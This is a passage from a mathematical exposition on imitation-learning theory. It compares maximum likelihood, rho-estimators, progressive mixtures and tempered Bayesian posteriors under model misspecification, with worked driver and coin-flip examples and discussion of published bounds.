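The maximum-likelihood policy $\hat\pi$ has the largest $R_n$ in the class. So $-\log R_n(\hat\pi)$ is at most $-\log R_n(\pi)$ for any fixed $\pi$, and the mean of the latter is $n\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^\pi)$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) \;\le\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi}) + \frac{2\log|\Pi|}{n} \;\le\; (2+H\log W)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) + \frac{2\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

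The second inequality uses the conversion factor $2+HG$ from the first section, with $G=\log W$.

For the progressive mixture $\bar P$ the derivation is shorter. Its squared Hellinger distance is at most its KL divergence, which is at most the smallest KL divergence in the class plus $\log|\Pi|/n$ in expectation. The same conversion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(\bar P,P^{\pi^\star}) \;\le\; (2+H\log W)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

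The two guarantees differ only by a factor of two in the estimation error. For $H=100$ and $W=10$, both have an approximation factor of 232. The example above reaches a factor of 24, so the bounds have the right order but are about ten times larger than the example shows is necessary.

### The price of high confidence

For a single dataset, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

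$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\log W\,\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{H\log W}{\delta}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}).$$

The $1/\delta$ comes from Markov's inequality, applied to how far the best policy's action probabilities are from the expert's on the recorded states. Bernstein's inequality avoids the $1/\delta$, but the estimation error then contains $H\log W\log(1/\delta)/n$. They show that maximum likelihood cannot avoid both at once.

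A variant of the driver example shows why. Suppose every trip is at night except for detours, which now occur on one trip in 2,300, and the learner has 230 recorded trips. About 90% of the time, the data contain no detour and maximum likelihood picks D. The other 10% of the time, a single detour is enough to make it pick N, whose squared Hellinger distance of 0.21 is about 240 times that of D. More data helps here because the expected log loss per trip is lower for D (0.10) than for N (0.22). With 23,000 trips, the probability of picking N falls to 0.03%.

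### Replacing the logarithm with a bounded function

The trouble in both examples is that one trajectory can have an almost unlimited effect on the log-likelihood. The ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed, replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues apply it to whole trajectories:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\sum_{i\le n} \tau\big(P^{\pi}(o^i)/P^{\pi'}(o^i)\big), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt x}{1+\sqrt x}.$$

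The sum compares $\pi$ with an alternative policy $\pi'$, and it is negative when $\pi$ predicts the recordings better. The estimator picks the policy $\pi$ whose largest sum over all alternatives $\pi'$ is smallest. The environment's unknown factors again cancel in the ratio.

In the first driver example, each detour adds almost exactly 1 to the sum comparing D with N, and each night trip subtracts 0.056. One detour now offsets about 18 night trips, whereas under log loss it outweighed a thousand. With ten detours and 2,300 night trips, the sum is −118, so the estimator picks D.

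The square roots in $\tau$ connect it to Hellinger distance. When trajectories come from the expert, the mean of $\tau$ is at most a constant times the squared distance from the expert to $\pi$, minus a smaller constant times the squared distance from the expert to $\pi'$. So a policy close to the expert cannot lose by much to any rival. The mean square of $\tau$ is also at most a constant times the sum of these two squared distances, which keeps the averages over $n$ recordings close to their means. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

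$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) \;\lesssim\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with no $H$, no $W$ and no $1/\delta$ in the approximation factor.

However, the constants in the proof are large. The approximation factor is 68, and the constant on the estimation error is in the hundreds. With $W=10$, the factor for maximum likelihood in expectation, $2+H\log W$, is below 68 for episodes of up to 28 actions.

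The larger obstacle is computation. Computing the estimator requires solving a maximisation inside a minimisation, and the loss depends on a product over the whole trajectory, so the loss does not split into one term per action. For a handful of policies, though, comparing every pair takes little computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues use this to remove the $1/\delta$ from maximum likelihood. At 95% confidence, the learner fits six policies by maximum likelihood, each on a separate twelfth of the data, and uses the ρ-estimator to choose among them on the remaining half. Each fit succeeds at least half of the time, so at least one of the six is very likely to be good. The approximation factor becomes $H\log W$, and the estimation error is of order $\log(|\Pi|W)\log(1/\delta)/n$. The factor $H$ remains. With 100,000 recorded trips in the first driver example, all six fits pick N about 99% of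 the time, so the ρ-estimator has no better policy to choose.

### A robust posterior

The same change works for averaging. Baraud and Birgé (2017), in *Robust Bayes-Like Estimation*, define a *ρ-posterior*, which for policies with prior $q$ has the weights

$$w(\pi) \;\propto\; q(\pi)\,\exp\!\Big(-\beta\,\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^n\tau\big(P^{\pi}(o^i)/P^{\pi'}(o^i)\big)\Big).$$

With $\beta=4$ this is close to Bayes' rule, because $4\tau(x)$ is within 1% of $-\log x$ for ratios $x$ between ½ and 2. Replacing $4\tau(x)$ with $-\log x$ gives exactly the ordinary posterior. Baraud and Birgé also show that when the model contains the truth, the two posteriors converge under suitable conditions, so the protection has little downside when there is plenty of data.

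An example with uniform distributions on $(0,t)$ shows why the ρ-posterior is needed. Suppose that each of $n$ observations comes from a narrow interval just above $t+100$ with probability $1/n$, and otherwise from the uniform distribution on $(0,t)$. The true distribution is then only $1/n$ from the uniform one in total variation distance. But more than half of datasets contain such an outlier, and then both maximum likelihood and the ordinary posterior put the upper end near $t+100$ instead of $t$. The ρ-posterior stays near the true distribution if the prior puts enough weight near some distribution that is close to the true one in Hellinger distance.

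Baraud (2021), in *From Robust Tests to Bayes-like Posterior Distributions*, later described the ρ-posterior as mainly of theoretical interest, because the maximum over rivals is hard to compute. The ρ-posterior also seems to offer no better guarantee than the ρ-estimator, even when the prior is a good guess. Baraud's alternative replaces the maxima with integrals, which random sampling can approximate, though this may still be difficult in high dimensions.

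### When the expert's probabilities are known

Someone training a small language model to copy a larger one can often look up the probability that the larger model gave to each recorded token. Rohatgi and colleagues use these probabilities in two ways. The first is to mix a little of the expert's probability into the learner's for every action during training, replacing $\pi_h$ with $(1-\lambda)\pi_h+\lambda\pi^\star_h$. The expert's probability for an action is then at most $1/\lambda$ times the mixed probability, so the log-ratio bound holds automatically. With $\lambda = 1/(H^2n)$, maximum likelihood has an approximation factor of order $H\log(Hn)/\delta$. The factor $H$ remains because the log-ratio can still be large at every step of a trajectory.

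The second mixes whole trajectory distributions. The learner maximises the likelihood of $\tfrac12(P^\pi+P^{\pi^\star})$, which means maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+\prod_{h=1}^H\frac{\pi_h(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)}{\pi^\star_h(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)}\Big).$$

No trajectory can now cost a policy more than $\log 2$ relative to the expert, and the approximation factor is a constant. (The printed proof bounds a chi-squared divergence by a KL divergence, but the inequality between the two runs the other way. The result still holds, because the chi-squared divergence from $P^{\pi^\star}$ to the half-and-half mixture is at most $\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi^\star},P^\pi)$.)

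This gives a robust posterior without any maximum over rivals. Start from equal weights and give each policy a weight proportional to

$$\prod_{i}\Big(1+\prod_h\frac{\pi_h(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)}{\pi^\star_h(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)}\Big).$$

These are the ordinary posterior weights for the class of half-and-half mixtures, so the progressive-mixture theorem applies to that class. The smallest KL divergence in it is at most $\min_\pi\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^\pi,P^{\pi^\star})$, by the chi-squared bound just mentioned. Removing the expert's half at the end multiplies the squared Hellinger distance by at most 12. The progressive mixture of the original policies with these weights, averaged per episode, therefore satisfies

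$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2 \;\le\; 12\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}) + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}\Big).$$

In the first driver example, a detour now outweighs only about seven night trips, so the weights settle on D.

### Can a better loss for single steps remove the factor?

All the constant-factor methods above score whole trajectories. Ordinary training instead sums a loss over individual actions, which is much easier to optimise. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for any loss of this kind, there is some class with a separate rule at each step for which a factor of order $H$ is unavoidable.

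In the construction, a prompt is a random string of $H$ bits, and the expert answers every prompt with the same secret string $z$. Each rule in the class contains a guess at all of $z$. At step $h$, the rule outputs the $h$-th bit of its guess, unless the prompt equals the guess or the answer so far contradicts the guess, in which case it outputs an error symbol. The best policy uses $z$ as its guess at every step and fails only when the prompt is $z$.

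A learner that chooses the rules in order knows only the first $h$ bits of $z$ when it chooses the rule for step $h$, so it has to guess the rest, and guess again whenever the next bit differs from its guess. Every distinct guess adds a prompt on which the finished policy fails. With $H=20$, the best policy fails on one of about a million prompts, while a learner that changes its guess only when a bit contradicts it fails on 10.5 on average. The theorem gives a factor of at least $H/8$ for every learner that chooses rules in this order and returns a member of the class, even if it knows the expert's rules up to the current step exactly.

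The posterior average does no better here, even though it is outside the class. After far fewer than a million recordings, it spreads its weight at each step almost evenly over all guesses that agree with the known bits of $z$. For $H=20$, its total probability of failure is equivalent to failing on about 18 prompts.

The failures in this construction are extremely rare, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a similar barrier exists when the best policy has a larger error. They also show that applying the ρ-estimator separately at each step achieves an approximation factor of order $H$ without any log-ratio bound.

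### The computational limit

Rohatgi and colleagues show a limit on efficient methods, including those that look at whole trajectories. The limit holds even for text models built on a linear function of known features, which gradient ascent fits efficiently when the expert is in the class. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor that is constant, or even a power of $\log H$, for all such models. The result covers improper learners, so it also applies to any posterior average that a computer can sample from efficiently.

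The assumption concerns *learning parity with noise*. The data are random strings of bits, each labelled by whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is even or odd, but a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that detecting the hidden pattern takes nearly exponential time in the length of the strings. In the proof, the expert reads such a string and outputs $H$ tokens, each biased towards the correct label by only about $1/\sqrt H$. Each token is so close to a fair coin flip that a linear model with small weights can approximate it well, but together the $H$ tokens carry a clear signal about the label. An efficient learner with a small approximation factor would have to reproduce that signal, and so could detect the hidden pattern.

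This theorem does not exclude a factor such as $\sqrt H$, which would improve on the factor of order $H$ that maximum likelihood with cross-validation achieves for these models in polynomial time. It also does not apply when the learner knows the expert's probabilities. For two possible tokens and bounded weights, Rohatgi and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that divides the sequence into blocks of any fixed length $K$ and reduces the factor to order $H/K$. Blocks of length $H^{1/3}$ give a factor of order $H^{2/3}$, but the running time is then close to exponential in $H^{2/3}$.

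### Is the factor an artefact of Hellinger distance?

Xu and colleagues argue for KL over Hellinger distance. Their theorem uses KL on both sides and has an approximation factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and they call the factor $H$ under Hellinger distance a "metric-induced artifact". They prefer KL because log-loss training minimises it and because any dependence on $H$ then falls on the estimation error, which more data can reduce.

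This argument does not rule out a large gap in behaviour, as the driver example shows. Maximum likelihood picks N, the best policy in KL, so the theorem of Xu and colleagues holds easily. But the number of trips on which N takes a wrong turn is still 46 times the number on which D departs from the driver's route. The gap is not specific to Hellinger distance, since it also appears in total variation, which measures the largest possible loss in average score. Using KL on both sides moves the factor into the error of the best policy, which can be up to $2+H\log W$ times as large in KL as in squared Hellinger distance.

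Rohatgi and colleagues had already objected to KL in 2025 because the smallest KL divergence between the expert and a policy in the class can be infinite even when the smallest Hellinger distance is arbitrarily close to zero. In Baraud's example, the expert follows a policy in the class, except that with probability $10^{-10}$ the expert does something this policy rules out. The KL divergence is then infinite, but no dataset of realistic size would reveal the difference. The log-ratio bound in the theorem of Xu and colleagues excludes such cases, but no realistic amount of data can confirm that the bound holds.

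The case for KL is stronger when even the best policy in the class is easy to tell apart from the expert, as is likely over a long text. Squared Hellinger distance is then close to its maximum, so a guarantee that multiplies it by any factor above 1 rules out almost nothing, while KL can still distinguish a good model from a poor one. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether their way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for training language models on general text.

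*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) converts a squared Hellinger guarantee into a KL guarantee for models whose final token is a single bit. It mixes a small amount $a$ of a fair coin flip into the learned probability of that bit, which multiplies the bound by a factor of order $\log(1/a)$ and adds a small term. This method is less useful for whole trajectories. Mixing in uniformly random sequences of $H$ bits only guarantees each sequence a probability of at least $a\,2^{-H}$, so the conversion factor again grows in proportion to $H$.

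## When does a posterior average do worse than the best single policy?

The simplest imitation problem is a coin flip, with one action per episode and no state. Suppose the policy class contains two coins, which land heads with probability 3/4 and 1/4. The expert is a third coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + b$, where $b = 1/(10\sqrt n)$ and $n$ is the number of recorded flips. For $n = 10{,}000$, this probability is 0.501.

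The 3/4 coin is a slightly better imitation of the expert. Its KL divergence from the expert is 0.1427, and the 1/4 coin's is larger by $2b\log 3 \approx 0.0022$. This difference is about thirty times $\log 2/n \approx 0.00007$, the estimation error in the progressive mixture's guarantee for two policies.

A learner that must return one of the two coins often returns the wrong one. If the expert is replaced by its mirror image at 0.499, the KL divergence between the two distributions of 10,000-flip datasets is only 0.08, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most 0.2. The error probabilities of any rule for choosing a coin therefore add up to at least 0.8 across the two experts, so the rule chooses wrongly at least 40% of the time for at least one expert. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that proper learners cannot have both a factor of 1 and a $1/n$ remainder,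 with a rougher inequality that gives one third instead of 40%.

The extension to episodes of $H$ flips makes all flips independent, so that the loss from choosing the wrong coin is $H$ times as large. This works when each step has its own coin, but not when all steps share one, because the learner then sees $nH$ flips. With $H = 100$, the error probability drops from 42% to about 2%. The claim does hold for a different expert, who flips once with probability 0.501 of heads and repeats the result for the rest of the episode. The recordings then contain only $n$ informative flips, and the loss from choosing the wrong coin is still $H$ times 0.0022.

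Audibert's *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* also proves a lower bound for larger classes. For the worst-case expert, a proper learner's expected excess over the best policy is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. With two coins and 10,000 flips, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of 0.0014. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), adding a complexity penalty to the empirical loss does not help, and the progressive mixture was long the only known method with the best possible expected rate.

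### The posterior on the same flips

With equal prior weights, the posterior odds of the 3/4 coin against the 1/4 coin are

$$3^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}.$$

In 10,000 flips from this expert, heads minus tails has mean 20 and standard deviation 100, so odds of $3^{100}$ for either coin are common. The final posterior puts almost all its weight on one coin, and that coin is the wrong one 42% of the time, the same rate as for maximum likelihood.

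Ties and near-ties between heads and tails more than make up for the wrong choices. When heads and tails are equal, the posterior average is a fair coin, whose KL divergence from the expert is almost zero. This is 0.143 lower than the best coin in the class achieves, a difference about 65 times the increase from a wrong choice. Exact ties occur on only 0.8% of datasets, but ties and near-ties together lower the expected KL by about 0.0022, while wrong choices raise it by 0.0009. The final posterior's expected KL is therefore slightly below that of the best coin.

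| | Expected KL | Datasets on which it is worse than the best coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best coin in the class | 0.1427 | |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.1437 | 42% |
| Final posterior | 0.1415 | 40% |
| Progressive mixture | about 0.07 | about 3% |

The progressive mixture does much better because the lead often switches between heads and tails during the 10,000 flips. Its weight on the 3/4 coin is roughly the fraction of the flips during which heads were ahead. That fraction is often well away from 0 and 1, so the mixture is often fairly close to a fair coin.

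The final posterior can do worse than the best coin in expectation. If the expert lands heads with probability 0.504, the posterior picks the wrong coin on only 21% of datasets, but each error now adds 0.0088 to the KL, and near-ties are rarer. Its expected KL is 0.00027 above that of the best coin, almost four times $\log 2/n$. For an expert at $\tfrac12 + 0.4/\sqrt n$, this excess shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. So the progressive mixture's guarantee, $K_{\min} + \log|\Pi|/n$ in expectation, does not hold for the final posterior when the expert is outside the class.

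### Why the published lemma fails

For episodes with one action, the invalid lemma of Xu and colleagues gives this same bound for the final posterior. The earlier counterexample was a single unlikely dataset, so the bound could still have held in expectation or with high probability. The coin example rules out both, because the bound fails on about 40% of datasets with the expert at 0.501 and fails in expectation with the expert at 0.504.

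The proof treats the final posterior's log loss on the recordings as if it were the loss on new actions, which can be misleading. In the coin example, suppose the recordings contain 4,950 heads and 5,050 tails. The posterior average is then practically the 1/4 coin, whose log loss per flip is 0.011 lower than the 3/4 coin's on these flips but 0.0022 higher on new ones.

The posterior can lose its sharp bound even for a single coin flip, which has no earlier state to average over. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the bound is lost only when one averages over the random states that the recordings visit.

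Their main theorem still holds because the proof given earlier does not use the lemma. The theorem has a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ on $K_{\min}$, and here the wrong coin adds only 1.5% to $K_{\min}$.

### Good on average, bad on some datasets

We can infer little about a single dataset from a small expected excess over the best policy in the class, because a mixture can beat that policy. The excess can be large and negative on a few datasets and positive on many others, as it is for the final posterior here.

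This also rules out the previous section's method for raising confidence, which fits several predictors on separate parts of the data and chooses among them. Each fit must succeed with reasonable probability, which a bound on a mixture's expected excess does not ensure. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) identifies a published proof for logistic regression that contained this error. It also cites a linear regression method with small expected excess that, for some data distributions, has constant excess with constant probability.

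The progressive mixture is less exposed, though not immune. Audibert considers two constant predictors and a family of losses that includes log loss, so the theorem covers the two coins. For every large $n$ there is an expert, and a probability $\epsilon > 0$, such that with probability at least $\epsilon$ the progressive mixture's excess is at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(e/\epsilon)}{n}}.$$

The proof uses an expert whose bias towards heads is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Occasionally, the first dozen or so flips are all tails, and tails stay in the majority for the rest of the flips. When this happens, nearly all the posteriors in the mixture favour the wrong coin.

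The probability of that event falls as a power of $n$. The theorem therefore rules out guarantees of the usual form, in which higher confidence adds only a multiple of $\log(1/\delta)/n$ to the bound. It leaves open a good guarantee at a fixed confidence, such as 95%, once $n$ is large.

Van der Hoeven and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by changing how the weights are updated. Let $\hat P_{i-1}$ be the current average before trajectory $i$. Ordinary Bayes multiplies the weight of $\pi$ by $P^\pi(o^i)$. Their version multiplies it by the *midpoint*

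$$\tfrac12 P^{\pi}(o^i) + \tfrac12 \hat P_{i-1}(o^i),$$

and the output is again the equal-weight average of all the predictors formed along the way.

In the coin example, suppose the current average is almost exactly the 3/4 coin. Under Bayes' rule, a head multiplies the odds of that coin by 3 and a tail divides them by 3. With midpoints, a head multiplies them by only 1.5, while a tail halves them. If heads and tails are about equally common, the odds of the leading coin tend to fall and the weights move back towards equal, so the final predictor is close to a fair coin. If the expert is the 3/4 coin, heads are common enough for its weight to keep growing.

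The general proof rests on the curvature of the logarithm. The log loss of a midpoint is lower than the average of the two log losses, by an amount that grows with the square of their difference. That squared term cancels the random fluctuations that would otherwise produce a $1/\sqrt n$ error. If the log losses of the current average and of any policy in the class differ by at most $m \ge 1$ on every trajectory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

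$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P) \;\le\; K_{\min} + \frac{2\log|\Pi| + 8m\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The coefficient of $K_{\min}$ is exactly 1. For the two coins, $m = \log 3$, and the second term is 0.0028 at 10,000 flips and 95% confidence. The bound is smaller than the loss from a wrong coin once there are about 16,000 flips or more.

For long episodes $m$ can be as large as $HG$, provided that $G$ also limits the log-ratio between any two policies in the class. Take the earlier example with a thousand policies, 100 actions per episode, $W = 10$ and $K_{\min} = 5$:

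| Trajectories | Progressive mixture, 95% confidence | Midpoint version, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.55 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 5.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 5.01 |

### Infinite classes, where more data may not help

With two coins, all these losses vanish as $n$ grows. But in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct an infinite class in which the posterior's actions remain worse than the best policy's however large $n$ gets.

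Their construction has two actions, and each state is an infinite list of bits. Rule $j$ takes the action given by bit $j$. A policy consists of a rule and an error rate, which is the probability that it departs from the rule and is the same in every state. In an example with illustrative numbers, 30% of states are easy and 70% are hard. Rule 0 matches the expert's action 80% of the time in both kinds of state. Every other rule always matches the expert in easy states, but in hard states each one's action is an independent fair coin flip, so each is wrong 35% of the time overall.

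Rule 0 is clearly the best, but the posterior abandons it. The reason is easiest to see by counting bits:

- A given bad rule matches all $n$ recordings with probability about $2^{-0.7n}$, so one of the first $2^{0.7n}$ or so probably does.
- The prior weight of rule $k$ falls off only slightly faster than $1/k$, so naming that rule takes about $0.7n$ bits. After that, the recordings cost almost nothing.
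- Rule 0 costs almost nothing to name, but encoding where the expert departs from it takes 0.722 bits per recording, the entropy of a coin with probability 0.2.

Since 0.70 is less than 0.722, bad rules beat the best one for all large $n$, though which bad rule leads changes with $n$. In general, this happens when the bad rules' error rate is below half the entropy of the best rule's error rate. The gap between the two error rates can approach 16 percentage points when the best rule errs 20% of the time.

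Yet the posterior average has an average log loss of about 0.70 bits, lower than the best single policy's 0.722. It spreads its weight over many bad rules. In easy states these rules all agree and are right, and in hard states they split about evenly, which gives a log loss of one bit. But if you always take the action the posterior average makes more probable, you are wrong 35% of the time, compared with 20% for the best policy. In total variation, the posterior average is 0.21 from the expert and the best policy is 0.10.

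When the action that the posterior average makes more probable is wrong, the right action had probability at most ½, so the log loss is at least one bit. The share of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the average log loss in bits. When the best rule errs 5% of the time, the posterior's error rate, averaged over sample sizes, is at most about 29% in the long run. Grünwald and Langford show that a different method avoids the failure and reaches the best error rate in the class. It chooses the rule with the smallest upper bound on its true error rate, where the bound depends on the rule's prior weight.

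### The same failure in ordinary regression

The classification example is artificial. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) looked for the same effect in linear regression, where the action is a number and the state is a list of inputs. In half of their simulated observations, the inputs and the output were all exactly zero. In the other half, the inputs were normally distributed, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/20.

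The candidate models use between 0 and 50 inputs and assume normal noise with the same variance everywhere. This noise assumption is the only thing wrong with the model class. The best candidate uses four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40, and its average prediction is correct for every state.

Over 30 runs, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs. Up to about a hundred observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. It recovered later, but took longer when the candidates could use up to 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, which a simulation cannot test. When the noise was constant, standard Bayes performed very well and the extra inputs did no harm. Averaging the posteriors over sample sizes, as the progressive mixture does, helped considerably but was still far from the best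 methods. Grünwald and van Ommen call the example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

Every candidate has the same noise everywhere, which is false of the data, but the spread of a mixture can vary. If many low-noise candidates agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their mixture is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, much like the data. For example, a predictive variance of 1/160 at zero and 1/20 elsewhere would lower the average log loss by 0.42 compared with the best candidate. The posterior lowers its log loss by spreading over individually poor models, and the average of their predictions is poor too.

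This can only happen when the class is not convex, because a convex class already contains every mixture of its members. For one coin flip, the class can be made convex by including every coin with a bias between 1/4 and 3/4. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that regression would require noise distributions that mix any number of normal distributions, which isn't practical. Policies have a similar difficulty, because their distributions over whole trajectories must form a convex set. If one coin is used for an entire episode, a mixture of two coins produces correlated flips, which no single coin can produce.

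### Raising the likelihood to a power

A common remedy is to weaken the data's influence on the weights. A *tempered posterior* uses

$$w_\eta(\pi) \;\propto\; q(\pi)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n P^\pi(o^i)\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

This is the learning rate $\eta$ from the first section, and $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. With this rate, $n$ trajectories count as roughly $\eta n$.

How small must $\eta$ be? Let $\bar\pi$ be the best policy in the class in KL, and suppose that every $\pi$ in a finite class satisfies

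$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P^{\pi^\star}}\bigg[\Big(\frac{P^\pi(o)}{P^{\bar\pi}(o)}\Big)^{\eta}\bigg] \le 1.$$

Markov's inequality and a union bound then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy's log-likelihood exceeds that of $\bar\pi$ by more than $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\eta$. With equal prior weights, the tempered posterior odds of any policy against $\bar\pi$ are therefore at most $|\Pi|/\delta$, however large $n$ is. Without tempering, odds of $3^{100}$ in the wrong direction were common in the coin example.

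When the expert is in the class, or the class is convex, the condition holds at $\eta = 1$. Otherwise the largest permitted $\eta$ depends on the unknown expert and can be tiny. It is about 0.07 for the driver who turns left 65% of the time and the two policies A and B. For the expert coin at 0.501 it is 0.0036, so 10,000 flips count as 36. The tempered posterior then stays near even weights, and its expected KL is about 0.005, compared with 0.143 for the best coin. (The size of this gain is partly luck, since an even mixture of these two coins happens to match this expert.)

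Tempering slows learning when the class is right. If the expert is the 3/4 coin and $\eta = 0.0036$, the weight on that coin is still only about 88% after a thousand flips, by which time ordinary Bayes is practically certain. The guarantees weaken accordingly. The progressive-mixture proof goes through with tempered weights, because $(\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,x_\pi^\eta)^{1/\eta} \le \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,x_\pi$ for nonnegative $x_\pi$, and it gives

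$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P) \;\le\; K_{\min} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\eta n}.$$

At $\eta = 0.4$ the estimation error in this bound is two and a half times as large as for ordinary Bayes.

### Choosing the power from data

The obvious method is to pick the $\eta$ whose posterior averages predicted each new observation best in log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this gives values close to 1 and does not cure the problem, because the mixture's log loss is the one thing that ordinary Bayes already does well. Their method, SafeBayes, instead minimises the expected loss of a single policy drawn from the posterior:

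$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\,\sum_{\pi} w_{i,\eta}(\pi)\,\big(-\log P^\pi(o^{i+1})\big),$$

where $w_{i,\eta}$ are the tempered weights after $i$ observations. A posterior spread over individually poor policies scores badly here, even if their mixture predicts well. The two criteria nearly agree when the posterior is concentrated, so SafeBayes departs far from $\eta = 1$ only when it is not.

In a version of the regression experiment with a hundred observations, SafeBayes set $\eta$ to about 0.4 and performed very well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many observations as with correct models, which is about as good as one could expect when half of the observations carry almost no information. Choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation also worked with squared error, but failed badly with log loss.

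When the models were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at averaging over models of different sizes. In a second experiment, which always included all 50 inputs, it did better than ordinary Bayes even though the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute this to the prior, under which coefficients are typically much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior, SafeBayes usually set the learning rate to ½ or ¼ and did almost as well as ordinary Bayes.

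SafeBayes takes a lot of computation, because the main experiment tried 25 values of $\eta$ and needed a posterior after every observation for each of them. The supporting theorem, an earlier result of Grünwald's, shows that the posterior concentrates on the policies closest to the expert in KL, but it averages the posteriors over sample sizes and requires bounded likelihood ratios within the class, a condition that the regression models in the experiments violate.

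*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites a later version of SafeBayes for generalised linear models, as well as alternatives that condition on coarsened data or replace log loss with another divergence.

Whether tempering is worthwhile depends on how the learner uses the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes when the goal is low log loss, as in compressing new recordings. SafeBayes is meant for other goals, such as low squared error. Its criterion also suits a learner that draws one policy from the posterior and uses it for every episode, and so loses the benefit of mixing policies.

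## What does it cost to replace an infinite policy class by a finite one?

For an infinite class, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, the finite-class theorems apply only to a finite subset that approximates it. A finer subset approximates the class better but has more members, so the logarithm of its size grows.

### Log-ratio covers

A *log-ratio cover* of precision $r$ is a finite subset of $\Pi$ such that every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ has a neighbour $\pi'$ in the subset with

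$$\big|\log\pi_h(a\mid s)-\log\pi'_h(a\mid s)\big|\le r\qquad\text{for every step, state and action.}$$

Let $N(r)$ be the size of the smallest such cover. The differences at the $H$ steps add up, so the log-probabilities that two neighbours assign to a whole trajectory can differ by up to $Hr$. Foster and colleagues therefore use a cover of precision $\varepsilon/H$ to get precision $\varepsilon$ for trajectories.

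With $K_{\min}$ again the smallest KL divergence from the expert to a policy in the class, the infinite-class theorem of Xu and colleagues reads, up to constants,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\hat\pi})\;\lesssim\;(1+\varepsilon)K_{\min}+\frac{(HG+1)\log(H\,N(r)/\delta)}{\varepsilon n}+Hr.$$

Here $N(r)$ is the size of a cover of $\Pi_0$, the set of rules available at one step. The bound replaces the $\log|\Pi_0|$ of the finite-class theorem with $\log N(r)$ and adds a term of order $Hr$.

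In the theorem, maximum likelihood optimizes over the whole infinite class, and the cover appears only in the proof. The posterior of Xu and colleagues is instead defined on the cover, with equal prior weights on its members. Their proof for the posterior again relies on the invalid lemma, but the finite-class theorem proved earlier for both learners applies directly to the cover, whose best member has a KL divergence of at most $K_{\min}+Hr$.

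Xu and colleagues define the cover by the one-sided condition $\log(\pi/\pi')\le r$, but their proofs use the two-sided condition above. One side is enough for a posterior on the cover, because the cover then contains a policy that predicts nearly as well as the best one in $\Pi$. For maximum likelihood the other side matters too, because the selected policy may give an expert action a much lower probability than its neighbour does. With a one-sided cover, the log-ratio bound $W=e^G$ limits the extra KL to at most $Wr$ per step, compared with $r$ for a two-sided cover.

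For the progressive mixture over the cover, averaged per episode, the bound is simpler:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P)\;\le\;K_{\min}+Hr+\frac{\log N(r)}{n}.$$

### An example with ten parameters

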